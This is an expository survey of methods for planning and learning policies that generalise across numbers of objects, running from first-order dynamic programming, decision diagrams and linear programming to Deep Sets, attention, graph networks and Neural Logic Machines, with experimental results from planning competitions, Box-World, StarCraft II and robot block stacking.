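Adding two value functions means combining every condition in one with every condition in the other. If the functions have m and n conditions, their sum can have m × n. In the worst case, repeating this makes the number of conditions grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

Many of the combined conditions are redundant or impossible, such as one that puts the same box in both Paris and Rome. Leaving an impossible condition in the list doesn't change the values, but it slows every later round. To remove it, the program must prove that it is contradictory, and no procedure can decide for every first-order formula whether it is contradictory.

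Gretton and Thiébaux (2012), in *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, which dates from 2004, tried to control this growth with simplification rules and an automatic theorem prover. They still found the method impractical after as few as three or four rounds on standard benchmarks such as the blocks world and logistics.

In some domains, the optimal value function has no finite description. Suppose trucks can drive only between cities joined by a road. The value of a state then depends on how many roads lie between the truck and its destination, and each distance needs its own condition. The previous section described the same problem in expressing "above" using only "on".

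A goal that covers every object causes a similar problem. If the agent earns a reward only when every box has reached its destination, the value depends on how many boxes are still elsewhere, which has no upper limit. A good policy can still be short, for example "deliver any box that isn't at its destination". Joshi and Khardon suggest that an algorithm that works with policies might therefore avoid some infinite value functions.

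### Decision diagrams

Joshi and Khardon kept the formulas smaller by storing them as first-order decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart whose tests are atoms with variables, such as in(B,C), and whose end points are numbers. To find a state's value, the program tries every assignment of objects to the variables and takes the highest number reached. Conditions that share tests can share parts of the diagram.

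Taking the maximum also allows the program to prune paths. It can delete a path without changing any value if, whenever that path is possible, another leads to an equal or higher number. Joshi and Khardon developed a pruning method that was orders of magnitude faster than an older one. The older method made running times prohibitive at three or four rounds.

The maximum can express "there is a box", but not "every box". For goals about every box, Joshi and Khardon used a shortcut from Sanner and Boutilier. The program solves the problem for one unnamed box and destination. Given a real instance, it adds up the Q-values for all the boxes and chooses the action with the highest total. This action is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, because delivering one box may interfere with delivering another.

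Joshi and Khardon tested their planner on problems from three international planning competitions:

- In a 2004 filing problem with 30 files and five folders, the planner succeeded in every run and earned a reward of 70.0. The best competitor with published results earned 57.7. The calculation converged within four rounds without approximation.
- In the 2006 tireworld, a car that may get a flat tyre has to cross a network of 16 to 44 locations. The road network makes the exact value function infinite, so the researchers stopped after seven rounds and used an approximation in the last four. Coverage was competitive with that of the other planners.
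- In a 2008 delivery domain, they stopped after five rounds and planned as if driving always worked. The planner had lower coverage than RFF, the only competitor to solve any of the problems, but found shorter plans. Neither solved the last three of the 15 problems.

Merging similar values made the diagrams even smaller. In the tireworld, merging values that differed by up to 10% of the maximum reward shortened planning time by more than 90%, but it also reduced coverage by about 15%.

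### First-order linear programming

Sanner and Boutilier found that exact methods could not compete on the 2004 and 2006 competition problems, even with decision diagrams of their own. They turned to an approximation whose size stays fixed while the program solves for it:

V(s) ≈ w₁b₁(s) + w₂b₂(s) + … + wₖbₖ(s)

Each b is a simple function of the state. For example, it might be 1 if some box is on a truck in Paris and 0 otherwise. The program only has to find the weights w. It does so by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. Here the constraints require that, for every state and action,

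V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ × expected value of V(s′)

where R(s) is the immediate reward. There are infinitely many states across all possible instances, but those that satisfy the same formulas give the same constraint, so the number of different constraints is finite. The program starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that its current weights violate most.

The program generates the functions by regression. It starts with the reward condition and works out which states could reach it in one move, then which could reach those states, and so on. It keeps the functions that receive enough weight.

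The following table gives average rewards on problems from the 2004 competition. FF-Replan assumes that each action will have its most likely outcome, and plans again when something else happens. The last column is for a planner that learned first-order rules by policy iteration.

| Problem | First-order linear programming | FF-Replan | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 5 boxes | 433 | 425 | 376 |
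| Delivery, 10 boxes | 366 | 346 | 0 |
| Delivery, 15 boxes | 0 | 279 | 0 |
| Blocks world, 11 blocks | 480 | 481 | 480 |
| Blocks world, 15 blocks | 470 | 0 | 468 |
| Blocks world, 18 blocks | 464 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks world, 21 blocks | 456 | 459 | 455 |

The blocks-world scores fall only slightly as blocks are added. The program failed with 15 boxes because its horizon was too short. It ran out of memory after seven rounds of generating functions, and the problem needed eight.

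On the 2006 problems, the method did best of the four planners compared in the blocks world but solved fewer tireworld problems than FF-Replan. It also needed facts that the competition's problem files left out, such as that a truck can be in only one city at a time. Without them, it did needless work on impossible states and produced very poor values. People had to add these facts by hand, and the planner did not compete in six of the ten domains because the rules did not allow changes after the domains were released.

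Sanner and Boutilier acknowledge that methods that learned from sample instances had since outperformed theirs. These methods can overfit to their small examples, but in practice a policy that works on one instance often works on larger ones too. A planner that reasons about every possible instance avoids that risk but needs considerable computation.

Gretton and Thiébaux had already combined the two approaches. They used regression only to generate candidate formulas, which takes far less computation than a full round of symbolic dynamic programming. In the blocks world, their program could carry regression back through 100 moves in under a minute. A learning algorithm then chose among the candidates using the solutions to small instances. This often produced an optimal general policy from very few examples.

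### One value function for each class of object

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, started from a different simplification. They assumed that the value of a state is roughly a sum of contributions from its objects, and that all objects of the same class contribute according to the same function. For a world ω, meaning one instance with its objects and the links between them, the value of state s is

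V_ω(s) = Σ_C Σ_{o in C} V_C(s[T_o])

The outer sum runs over the classes, and the inner sum over the objects of each class in that world. T_o is the small set of facts that matter for object o, such as its own health and the health of the objects linked to it. s[T_o] gives those facts in state s.

One test domain was Freecraft, an open-source war game. A battle between three footmen and three enemies gives a sum of six terms, one for each unit, and a battle of four against four gives eight. The functions for footmen and enemies stay the same, so the larger battle requires no further learning.

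To find these functions, the program samples some small worlds and solves one linear program with constraints from all of them. Guestrin and colleagues proved that this loses little compared with using every possible world. Let V* be the optimal value function, V̂ the sum fitted to all worlds, and Ṽ the sum fitted to the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖V* − Ṽ‖ ≤ ‖V* − V̂‖ + ε R_max

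where R_max is the largest reward a single object can bring. The bars stand for the average error over worlds and starting states, weighted by how likely each is. The number of sampled worlds needed grows only polynomially with 1/ε, ln(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and the number of parameters in the class functions. It also depends polynomially on constants that describe how quickly large worlds become rare.

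This theorem gives only a limited guarantee of size generalisation. If no sum of class functions fits the domain well, ‖V* − V̂‖ is large and more samples won't reduce it. The proof also assumes that the probability of a world with n objects falls at least exponentially as n grows. Very large worlds therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, so the value function could be badly wrong on them without violating the bound.

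The Freecraft experiments tested worlds larger than the one used for planning. Guestrin and colleagues used a rough model of the game to compute a policy for three footmen against three enemies, and the policy won in the real game. The footmen attacked one enemy together, then moved on to others as the first weakened. With the same class functions and no further planning, four footmen beat four enemies, but five narrowly lost to five. The researchers attribute the loss to the enemies' positions, which matter more in larger battles and which their model left out. These are single wins and losses, so they give only a rough idea of where performance begins to fall.

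In another scenario, peasants gather resources to train footmen, who then attack a strong enemy. The researchers planned with two peasants and two footmen, then used the resulting value function with nine peasants and three footmen. This raised the number of state-action pairs from about 10⁶ to more than 10¹³. In the original world the footmen waited until there were two of them before attacking, but in the larger world they waited until there were three, and killed the enemy while losing only one footman. Planning for the larger world directly was infeasible, but choosing each action with the existing value function was still fast.

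### When a sum is a bad approximation

A sum works poorly when an object's contribution depends on many other objects. In the Paris task, the agent earns its reward if at least one box is in Paris, so a second box adds nothing. Summing a class function fitted to worlds with a single box would give ten boxes in Paris ten times the value of one. If each delivery carried a small penalty, the agent would still make nine useless deliveries.

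The opposite error occurs when objects are valuable only together. Suppose a door opens only when two switches are on. Adding up a separate value for each switch would credit the agent with half the reward for turning on one, even if the other is broken.

Functions of pairs or triples of linked objects can capture some of these effects, and Guestrin and colleagues used triples in Freecraft. Splitting a class into subclasses can also help. In a simulated computer network, their program learned to distinguish servers, intermediate machines and machines at the edge, because a broken server can set off failures throughout the network. This division brought the values much closer to those from planning for each network separately.

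Guestrin and colleagues expected their method to struggle in robot football, where many players constantly affect one another, and in the blocks world, where the reward can depend on the positions of many blocks. Their model also assumes that the links between objects stay fixed, but every move in the blocks world changes which block is on which.

### Acting on many objects at once

So far, adding objects has mostly meant more states. If the agent can act on any group of objects at once, the number of actions also grows exponentially with the number of objects. Marwitz, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions*, give the example of a mayor who can impose travel bans during an epidemic. In a town of 20 people, the mayor could ban any of 2²⁰ (about a million) groups from travelling.

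If the citizens are interchangeable, the planner, Foreplan, needs to record only how many are sick and how many are travelling. It can count the two separately because no rule in this model depends on whether the same person is both sick and travelling. Together with whether there is an epidemic, this gives 21 × 21 × 2 = 882 states for 20 people, compared with 2⁴¹, or about two trillion, if each person is listed separately. An action specifies how many travellers and how many non-travellers to ban. If ten of the 20 people are travelling, there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible actions.

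Foreplan calculates the probability of the next state by taking the probability of a change for one representative person and multiplying it by the number of ways the change could happen. For example, if three of five sick people recover, there are ten possible groups of three. The counts lose no information relevant to the model, so the solution is exact.

Foreplan's running time grows polynomially with the number of interchangeable objects, even when the agent can act on any group of them. But it grows exponentially with the number of properties that must be counted together and with the number of separate counts. A faster version approximates the value function with a weighted sum, much as Sanner and Boutilier did.

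Marwitz and colleagues compared both versions with value iteration on decision diagrams and with approximate linear programming that treats every object separately. The table shows the largest instances each method solved within the time limit of 15 hours for the delivery task and two hours for the others.

| Task | Value iteration | Ordinary linear programming | Foreplan, exact | Foreplan, approximate |
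|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic (people) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 191 |
| Network maintenance (computers) | 11 | 12 | 64 | 94 |
| Delivery between three cities (boxes and trains) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

The advantage of exact planning over ordinary linear programming varies widely by task. It could handle more than five times as many computers, but no more boxes. The approximate version handled many more objects in every task. For towns of two to ten people, at most 3% of its actions differed from the optimal ones, but there was no exact policy to compare it with for 191 people.

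Unlike symbolic dynamic programming, Foreplan computes a new solution for each instance size, so a policy for 20 people isn't automatically a policy for 21. It also relies on large groups of interchangeable objects to reduce computation. If every person had a different risk of falling ill, each group would have only one member, and the number of states would again grow exponentially.

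## How can a neural network accept any number of objects?

In an ordinary neural network, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Suppose a scene has five objects with four features each, and the first layer has 64 units. The layer then has 5 × 4 × 64 = 1,280 weights. A sixth object would add four more inputs, and the network has no weights for them.

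Now suppose the network contains a small function that takes two objects at a time. Its first layer receives eight numbers, so with 64 units it has 8 × 64 = 512 weights. The network applies this function to every ordered pair of objects, 20 times for five objects and 380 times for twenty, using the same 512 first-layer weights each time. Researchers call this reuse weight sharing.

The network still has to turn 20 or 380 results into something of fixed length. The simplest way is to add them up, which works for any number of results in any order. Taking the mean or the maximum does too. Designs differ mainly in what the shared function takes as input, and each choice is an assumption about the task.

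### Objects that contribute separately

The simplest design applies a function φ to each object separately, adds the results, and applies another function ρ to the total:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), summing over all objects x in the set X

*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) gave this design its name. The design suits the earlier problem of finding a solar system's centre of mass. If φ outputs each planet's mass and its mass times its position, ρ only has to divide the total of mass times position by the total mass, however many planets there are.

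A function is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes its output. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function of a set can be written in the form above if the possible objects are countable, meaning they could all be put in a numbered list. For objects with continuous features, such as positions, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) also states the continuous result for sets of a fixed size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover varying numbers of objects with continuous features.

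It also doesn't show that φ and ρ are easy to learn. For example, φ could assign each possible object its own digit in a very long number. The total would then identify the whole set, but ρ would have to learn everything about how the set determines the output. The design is most useful when the objects contribute to the output more or less separately.

Some tasks need an output for each object. The layer should then be permutation equivariant, so that swapping two inputs swaps the corresponding outputs. For a standard layer with one number per object, Zaheer and colleagues proved that this is possible only if the layer has the form

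yᵢ = σ( λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ )

where σ is the nonlinear function. An unrestricted layer for 20 objects has 400 weights, and this one has only λ and γ. In such a layer, treating all objects alike forces the weights to be shared.

### Pairs of objects

Many questions are about how objects relate to each other, such as which object is farthest from the grey one. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed the relation network, which applies a shared function g to every pair:

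RN(O) = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

A relation network has to learn from the features of each pair of objects whether they are related and what follows from the relation, because its input doesn't specify which objects are related. It learns one function for this and runs it n² times, once for each pair. Santoro and colleagues point out that a flat network would have to learn the same function about n² times, once for each pair of input positions.

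On CLEVR, a set of questions about images of simple three-dimensional shapes, a standard image and text network answered 52.3% correctly, and adding a relation network raised this to 95.5%. On questions that compare the attributes of two objects, the score rose from 53.0% to 97.1%. This is good evidence for computing over pairs of objects, but not for generalising to different numbers of objects, because the "objects" were the cells of a fixed grid laid over the image.

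The computation needed to consider every pair grows with the square of the number of objects. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) calls this the main issue with the design, since the computation quickly becomes prohibitive.

### Learning which pairs matter

In a crowded scene, most pairs are irrelevant to any given question. Self-attention, the central operation in the Transformer networks behind today's language models, learns how much each object should take from each of the others. Three learned matrices turn each object's vector into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The object's new vector is a weighted average of all the values:

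xᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key, and qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well object i's query matches object j's key. Suppose block a's scaled scores are 2 for the block on top of it, 0 for itself and 0 for a third block. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights in block a's new vector are about 79% for the block on top and about 11% for each of the other two.

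*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, which runs several attention operations in parallel, so one can track which blocks support which while another tracks colour. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes attention as message passing between all members of a set. The order of the inputs has no effect on how the network treats them unless information about position is added, as language models do for each word.

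The weights for each object add up to 1, so giving more weight to one of the other objects leaves less for the rest. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* also tried weights without this constraint, for tasks in which several objects may matter equally. Either way, the network computes a score for every pair of objects, so the amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of objects.

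### Relations supplied as a graph

A symbolic state already says which objects are related. A graph network uses this information directly. It represents each object as a node and each relation as an edge from a sender to a receiver, and objects without an edge between them don't influence each other directly. Battaglia and colleagues describe a general version that keeps a vector for each edge, a vector for each node and one global vector for the whole scene. One round of updates has the form

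- e′ = φᵉ(e, v_receiver, v_sender, u) for each edge
- v′ = φᵛ(aggregate of incoming e′, v, u) for each node
- u′ = φᵘ(aggregate of all e′, aggregate of all v′, u) for the scene

For example, in a tower with c on b and b on a, we draw an edge from each block to the one beneath it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let every vector be a single number that starts at 0, and we choose the three functions by hand to count the blocks above each block.

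1. Update the edges. The edge function adds 1 to the sender's value, so both edges get the value 1.
2. Add up the edges coming into each node. The total is 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, which has nothing on top of it.
3. Update the nodes. The node function simply keeps this total, so a and b now have the value 1 and c has 0.
4. Aggregate all the edges. Their sum is 2.
5. Aggregate all the nodes. Taking the maximum gives 1.
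6. Update the global vector. The global function ignores the edges and keeps the maximum, so u becomes 1.

After one round, a's value counts only the block directly on top of it. In the second round, the edge from b to a gets the value 1 + 1 = 2, which is the correct number of blocks above a. The same functions work for a tower of any height, given enough rounds. Except through the global vector, information travels only one edge per round, so a block with ten others above it needs ten rounds.

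In a real graph network, φᵉ, φᵛ and φᵘ are small neural networks that learn from data. *GADAR* (2026), a planning system, still uses this design. It runs nine rounds of edge, node and global updates on vectors of 64 numbers, and combines each node's incoming edges by attention.

Battaglia and colleagues also show that the other designs are special cases. Deep Sets leaves out the edge update. A relation network leaves out the node update and computes the global vector directly from the edges. In attention, the edge function outputs a weight and a vector, and each node takes the weighted average of these vectors.

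### The argument for combinatorial generalisation

Battaglia and colleagues argue that this structure favours combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new situations by combining familiar parts. People understand complicated systems as interacting entities, and a few kinds of entity and interaction can form an enormous number of systems. A flat network learns one function of the whole system, so what it learns about one system may not transfer to another. A graph network learns how a single edge and a single node should change, so it can apply the same functions to an unfamiliar system, which still consists of edges and nodes.

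Using the same edge function for every pair of objects also gives that function more training data. A scene with four balls, all connected by springs, provides twelve examples of one ball acting on another, and all twelve train the same function. The designer decides how the computation is organised, and the network learns what each function does, so the designer doesn't have to write the rules by hand, as in older symbolic systems.

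The argument assumes that the parts remain familiar as the number of objects grows. In the first round they do, because an edge between two blocks has the same inputs in a tower of three as in a tower of thirty. Later rounds take the results of earlier rounds as inputs, and these can depend on the tower's height. If a network learned the counting functions above from towers of up to four blocks, its edge function has only had to add 1 to 0, 1 or 2. In a tower of ten, it must also add 1 to numbers as large as 8, and the architecture does not ensure that a learned function will do that correctly.

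Battaglia and colleagues also note that recursion and conditional loops are hard to represent as graphs, and that message passing cannot tell some graphs apart.

### Turning atoms into a graph

An edge in a graph network joins two nodes, but a logical atom can have one argument, or three or more. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of representing a state. For the tower in the last example, the true atoms are on(c,b), on(b,a), ontable(a) and clear(c).

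**Nodes for objects only.** The graph has three nodes and two edges. Atoms with one argument become features of a node, so c's features record that it is clear. An atom with two or more arguments becomes a labelled edge between each pair of its arguments. This is compact but loses information. In Müller and colleagues' version the edges have no direction, so on(c,b) and on(b,c) produce the same edge, and the network has to infer from other facts which block is on top. Atoms with three arguments also become ambiguous, because edges connecting a driver, a parcel and a city may come from one atom about all three or from three separate atoms.

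**Nodes for objects and atoms.** The three objects and four atoms each get a node, which makes seven nodes in total. Six edges connect the atoms to their arguments, each labelled with the argument's position. The edge from on(c,b) to c has the label 1 and the edge to b has the label 2, which distinguishes on(c,b) from on(b,c). *Vejde* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2025) uses a graph of this kind and extends it to numerical facts by multiplying the vector for a property by the property's value.

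**Messages directly over atoms.** The relational graph neural network (R-GNN) doesn't build an ordinary graph. It has one small network for each predicate. The network for "on" takes the vectors of both blocks and produces a message for each of them:

(message to c, message to b) = MLP_on(h_c, h_b)

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary small network, and h_c is the current vector of block c. The model combines each object's messages, for example by taking their maximum, and uses the result to update that object's vector. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022) explains that one small network per predicate is enough for every instance of a domain, because all instances share the same predicates.

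The goal has to be part of the input too. In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026), Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues add each goal atom to the input with one of two labels, depending on whether it is already true. Without these labels, a network may be unable to determine whether a goal atom with more than one argument is true. *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a graph with an edge between every two objects and attached a second graph for the goal.

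The choice of encoding can decide whether a policy is possible at all. *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains* (Horčík and Šír, 2024) studies states that require different actions but that the network can't distinguish. However, an encoding that preserves more information isn't always better in practice. *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners* (Horčík, Šír and colleagues, 2025) compares existing encodings for networks that guide a planner's search. The smallest encoding, which uses nodes only for objects, did best, partly because it was fast to evaluate.

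Müller and colleagues' timings suggest the opposite. To choose actions for the same states from ten domains, their networks took an average of 3.1 hours with nodes for objects only, 0.6 hours with nodes for atoms as well, and 0.7 hours with messages over atoms. One possible reason is that the researchers represent available actions as atoms too. With nodes for objects only, an action with five arguments then adds an edge for every pair of arguments, which cancels out the benefit of having fewer nodes.

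### A table for every number of arguments

Some rules involve three objects. For example, if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) presents a network designed for rules like this. The network has one set of tables for properties of single objects, another for relations between two objects and, if the designer allows it, another for relations between three. Each entry represents the probability that a ground atom is true. In the three-block tower, "clear" has three entries, and "on" has six because the tables leave out pairs of an object with itself.

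Each layer of the network prepares the tables with three operations:

- Reduction removes a variable by taking the maximum or minimum over all objects, which corresponds to "for some y" or "for every y".
- Expansion adds a variable that makes no difference, for example by copying clear(x) to every pair (x,y).
- Permutation reorders the arguments, so that on(x,y) and on(y,x) are available together.

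A small network then combines the values for each entry, using the same weights for all entries in tables with the same number of arguments. In the tower, the maximum of on(y,x) over all y is 1 for a and b and 0 for c. The small network can learn to reverse these values, which gives "clear". A later layer can expand "clear" to pairs and combine clear(x) with clear(y) to find the pairs where x can legally be put on y. Each layer works like one step of deduction, using learned rules instead of rules from a template.

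The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects, but the tables grow quickly:

| Objects | Entries for a relation between two objects | Entries for a relation between three objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 |

A layer often has 8 or 16 such relations of each kind, and Dong and colleagues suggest keeping the number of objects below about 1,000. Message passing over atoms takes much less computation when few atoms are true. For example, in a state with 1,000 blocks, fewer than 1,000 atoms of the form on(x,y) can be true, because each block stands on at most one other.

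In 2019, Dong and colleagues trained a Neural Logic Machine on problems with at most 12 blocks, and it solved all its test problems with 50 blocks. They also report perfect scores for finding paths in graphs of 50 nodes, but the target was always four steps away and training had included distances of up to five, so the larger graphs did not require longer chains of reasoning. They also had to choose the number of layers for each problem and train on gradually harder instances.

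### Choosing among a varying number of actions

The network's output has to vary in size too, because more objects mean more possible actions. If each action applies to a single object, the network can score each action from its object's vector. *Size Independent Neural Transfer for RDDL Planning* (2019) does this after adding a summary of the whole state to every object's vector. The summary is the maximum of each feature over all objects, which worked better in the paper's tests than a sum or an average.

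Actions with several arguments are harder to handle. One option is to predict the value of the state that each action would lead to, then choose the action with the best predicted value. The network then has to process every possible next state, and larger instances usually have more of them.

Müller and colleagues instead add an object for each applicable action. If the agent can move a onto b, they add an object m and the atom move(m,a,b). After message passing, m's vector contains information about both blocks. The network combines this vector with the sum of the original objects' vectors to predict the action's Q-value, so it can score every action in a single pass over the current state. Evaluating the next states instead took about four times as long when the network had nodes only for objects, and about 18 times as long when it also had nodes for atoms.

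This method can fail in training, though. Müller and colleagues trained networks on optimal plans, which label only one action in each state. The networks learned accurate Q-values for those actions (here, a Q-value is the cost of reaching the goal, so lower is better). But they gave the other actions almost the same values, so they often chose at random. The researchers added a penalty whenever the predicted cost of an unchosen action was less than the optimal cost plus 1. With R-GNNs, this raised the average gap between chosen and unchosen actions from 0.71 to 4.69.

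Aichmüller and colleagues score states that may be several moves away. They give each state its own object, but describe the state only by the atoms that would change. For example, a move of a from the table onto b is described by on(a,b) becoming true and ontable(a) and clear(b) becoming false. This uses less than a tenth of the memory needed to encode every state separately.

Scoring every action still becomes expensive when actions have many arguments, because n objects and p arguments give up to nᵖ combinations. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* avoids this by choosing one part of the action at a time:

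π(a | s) = π₀(a₀ | s) × π₁(a₁ | a₀, s) × π₂(a₂ | a₀, a₁, s) × …

Here a₀ is the type of action, and a₁, a₂ and so on are its arguments. To choose a move, the network first picks a block, marks its node, and runs two more rounds of message passing so that other nodes' vectors can reflect the choice. It then picks a destination. With 20 clear blocks, the network chooses among 20 blocks and then among 20 destinations, instead of among all 400 possible moves at once. It leaves out options that would break the rules, and goes back a step if no legal destination remains.

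The choice of destination has to depend on the choice of block. Suppose putting a on b and putting c on d are equally good, and the policy should choose each half the time. If it picked the block and the destination independently, it would put a on d or c on b half the time.

The same system handles actions on any group of objects by making a separate yes-or-no choice for each one. For the mayor in the previous section, this means computing 20 probabilities instead of comparing about a million possible travel bans. But separate random choices can't be coordinated. If a policy should ban exactly one of two people, each with equal probability, separate choices would ban both or neither half the time.

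### What the design guarantees

All these networks can run on any number of objects, within the limits of memory and time. Renaming or reordering the objects doesn't change how the networks treat them, provided the input contains no names. Battaglia and colleagues note that adding an index to each node's features makes the order matter again. R-GNNs therefore start every object with the same vector of zeros, and Nyberg and Johnson start each object with a vector for its type.

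The design doesn't guarantee correct answers when there are more objects than in training, because a learned function may receive values outside the range it was trained on, as in the tower of ten.

When the task suits the design, a network can stay accurate on sets much larger than those it was trained on. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to sum at most ten digits and tested them on as many as 100. Deep Sets generalised much better than two standard networks that read the digits one after another. But when the digits were handwritten images, its accuracy fell as the sums got longer. With a 1% chance of misreading each digit, the probability of misreading at least one of 50 digits is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

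## What have experiments in games and robot manipulation shown?

Researchers usually test whether a relational agent can handle more objects than it was trained on by comparing it with an agent that lacks the relational part. The comparison is fair only if both agents had the same information, a similar number of weights and equally careful tuning. It also matters whether the non-relational agent learned the training task at all.

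### Box-World

Box-World, the game of keys and locked boxes from the first section, takes place in a room of 12 by 12 cells. A key opens the lock of the same colour and works only once, so opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. Zambaldi and colleagues did not tell their agent which cells contained objects. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, turned the picture into a grid of vectors. Attention then treated every cell as a possible object. The agent took the maximum of each feature over all the cells and used these values to choose its move.

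The control agent received the same input but used three to six blocks of further convolutions in place of attention. Each block has two layers, and each layer passes information only to neighbouring cells, so information travels roughly 6 to 12 cells in total. Attention can compare a key with a lock on the far side of the room in one step. The researchers tuned the learning rate and varied the control's depth, but don't report giving the two agents the same number of weights.

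The relational agent solved more than 98% of levels like those in training, and the control agent solved less than 75%. To learn the game, the relational agent needed only one layer of attention when the dead ends were one box long, but more layers when they were three boxes long.

As the first section described, the relational agent still solved most levels with longer paths, while the control agent solved almost none. This difference was far larger than in training. The levels with longer paths didn't necessarily contain more boxes, though, because a training room could already contain 16, with up to four dead ends of three boxes each and up to four boxes on the path.

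A second test required the agents to reach the gem using pairs of keys and locks that had appeared in training only on dead ends, where opening the box lost the agent a point and ended the level. The relational agent solved 97% of these levels and the control agent 13%. Never opening those locks was always correct in training, so the control agent may have scored low because it learned to avoid specific colours, whereas the relational agent seems to have learned a general rule about keys and locks.

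### Lava rivers and larger rooms

Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Grid-to-Graph*, gave their agent more spatial information by making every grid cell a node in a graph and adding labelled edges for relations such as "directly to the left of" and "somewhere above". They also tested a simpler version of Box-World, with a path of only two boxes and one dead end. Their graph network learned this version better than a convolutional network within ten million steps. The original agents had needed 200 million to 1.4 billion steps on the full game, so this result concerns learning speed on an easier problem.

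They tested generalisation in a game where the agent has to find gaps in rivers of lava. They trained on maps with two rivers and tested on maps of the same size with one or three. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The Neural Logic Machine, the network with tables of relations described in the previous section, received the same spatial relations as the graph network.

| Network | Two rivers (training) | One river | Three rivers |
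|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| Graph network | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 |

All three networks learned the training maps equally well, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one in Box-World. The test is mild, though, because a third river repeats a familiar subproblem. The graph and convolutional networks had about the same number of weights, but most of the convolutional network's weights were in layers that depend on the absolute position of each cell, while the graph network took a maximum over all cells. The graph network's advantage could therefore come from ignoring absolute positions as well as from the added relations.

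In another game, the agent has to pick the right weapon for the right monster, using a list of facts that changes in every episode. Jiang and colleagues trained on a 6 by 6 grid and tested on a 10 by 10 grid, which increased the number of nodes from 36 to 100. The graph network's win rate rose from 86.3% to 96.6%. But there were still only two monsters and two weapons, and a larger grid is easier because it leaves more space to escape.

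In a third test, the only way across the lava was through a pair of portals. The researchers added edges to tell the relational agents where the portals led. The convolutional agent had no such information, so its return of 0.040 isn't evidence that it reasons less well. Even with the extra edges, returns were only 0.096 for the graph network and 0.158 for the Neural Logic Machine.

### More units to control

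Zambaldi and colleagues also tested their agents on seven small scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II. The following table gives mean scores, with the best earlier result by a learning agent and the score of one human grandmaster.

| Scenario | Relational agent | Control | Best earlier agent | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 27 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 196 | 187 | 104 | 177 |
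| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 62 | 61 | 50 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 303 | 295 | 132 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 736 | 602 | 125 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 4,906 | 5,055 | 3,351 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 123 | 120 | 6 | 133 |

These scores were records in six scenarios in 2018, but the control agent showed most of the same improvement. Zambaldi and colleagues attribute the shared gains to a better learning algorithm, better tuning, longer training and other changes. Attention made a large difference in only one scenario, and the control agent did better in Collect Minerals And Gas.

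To test generalisation, the researchers took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines and gave them between one and ten. More marines should allow an agent to collect in several places at once. The best relational agent generalised better than the control agent, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. The researchers concluded that the question needed more work.

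Other evidence on varying numbers of agents is similarly mixed. The footmen in Freecraft coped with one extra unit on each side but not with two. Jiang and colleagues also describe NerveNet, a graph network from 2018 that controls simulated snakes and centipedes using one node for each movable body part. It generalised better than a plain network, including to bodies of different sizes. But a body part always connects to the same few neighbours, whereas a marine may have to coordinate with any other marine.

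### Stacking more blocks

In robot manipulation, the agent also has to grasp and place the objects. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Li, Jabri and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to build a tower of six blocks. The agent received the exact position and speed of each block and earned a reward for each block at its target. Its policy was a graph network that used attention to pass messages between all the blocks.

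The researchers compared three ways of training. The agent could start with six blocks, practise with a random number from one to six, or follow a curriculum that began with one block and added another each time the agent mastered the current number. The graph network learned to stack six blocks only with the curriculum, and a plain network failed even with it.

The trained agent built towers of four blocks in 93% of attempts, five in 84% and six in 75%. The curriculum included all three sizes, so these are training results. An earlier system by Nair and colleagues, which learned partly from human demonstrations, succeeded in 91%, 50% and 32% of attempts and needed 37 to 77 times as many steps.

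The comparison with the plain network is weaker than it may seem, because Li and colleagues ran the graph network with three random seeds but the alternatives with one, and people decided when to add a block by looking at success rates. A different schedule might have suited the plain network better. Still, something about the graph network clearly helped it transfer skills from one stage to the next. Its performance dropped each time a block was added but usually recovered quickly. Recovery was slow only at the step from one block to two, when the network first had to handle more than one object.

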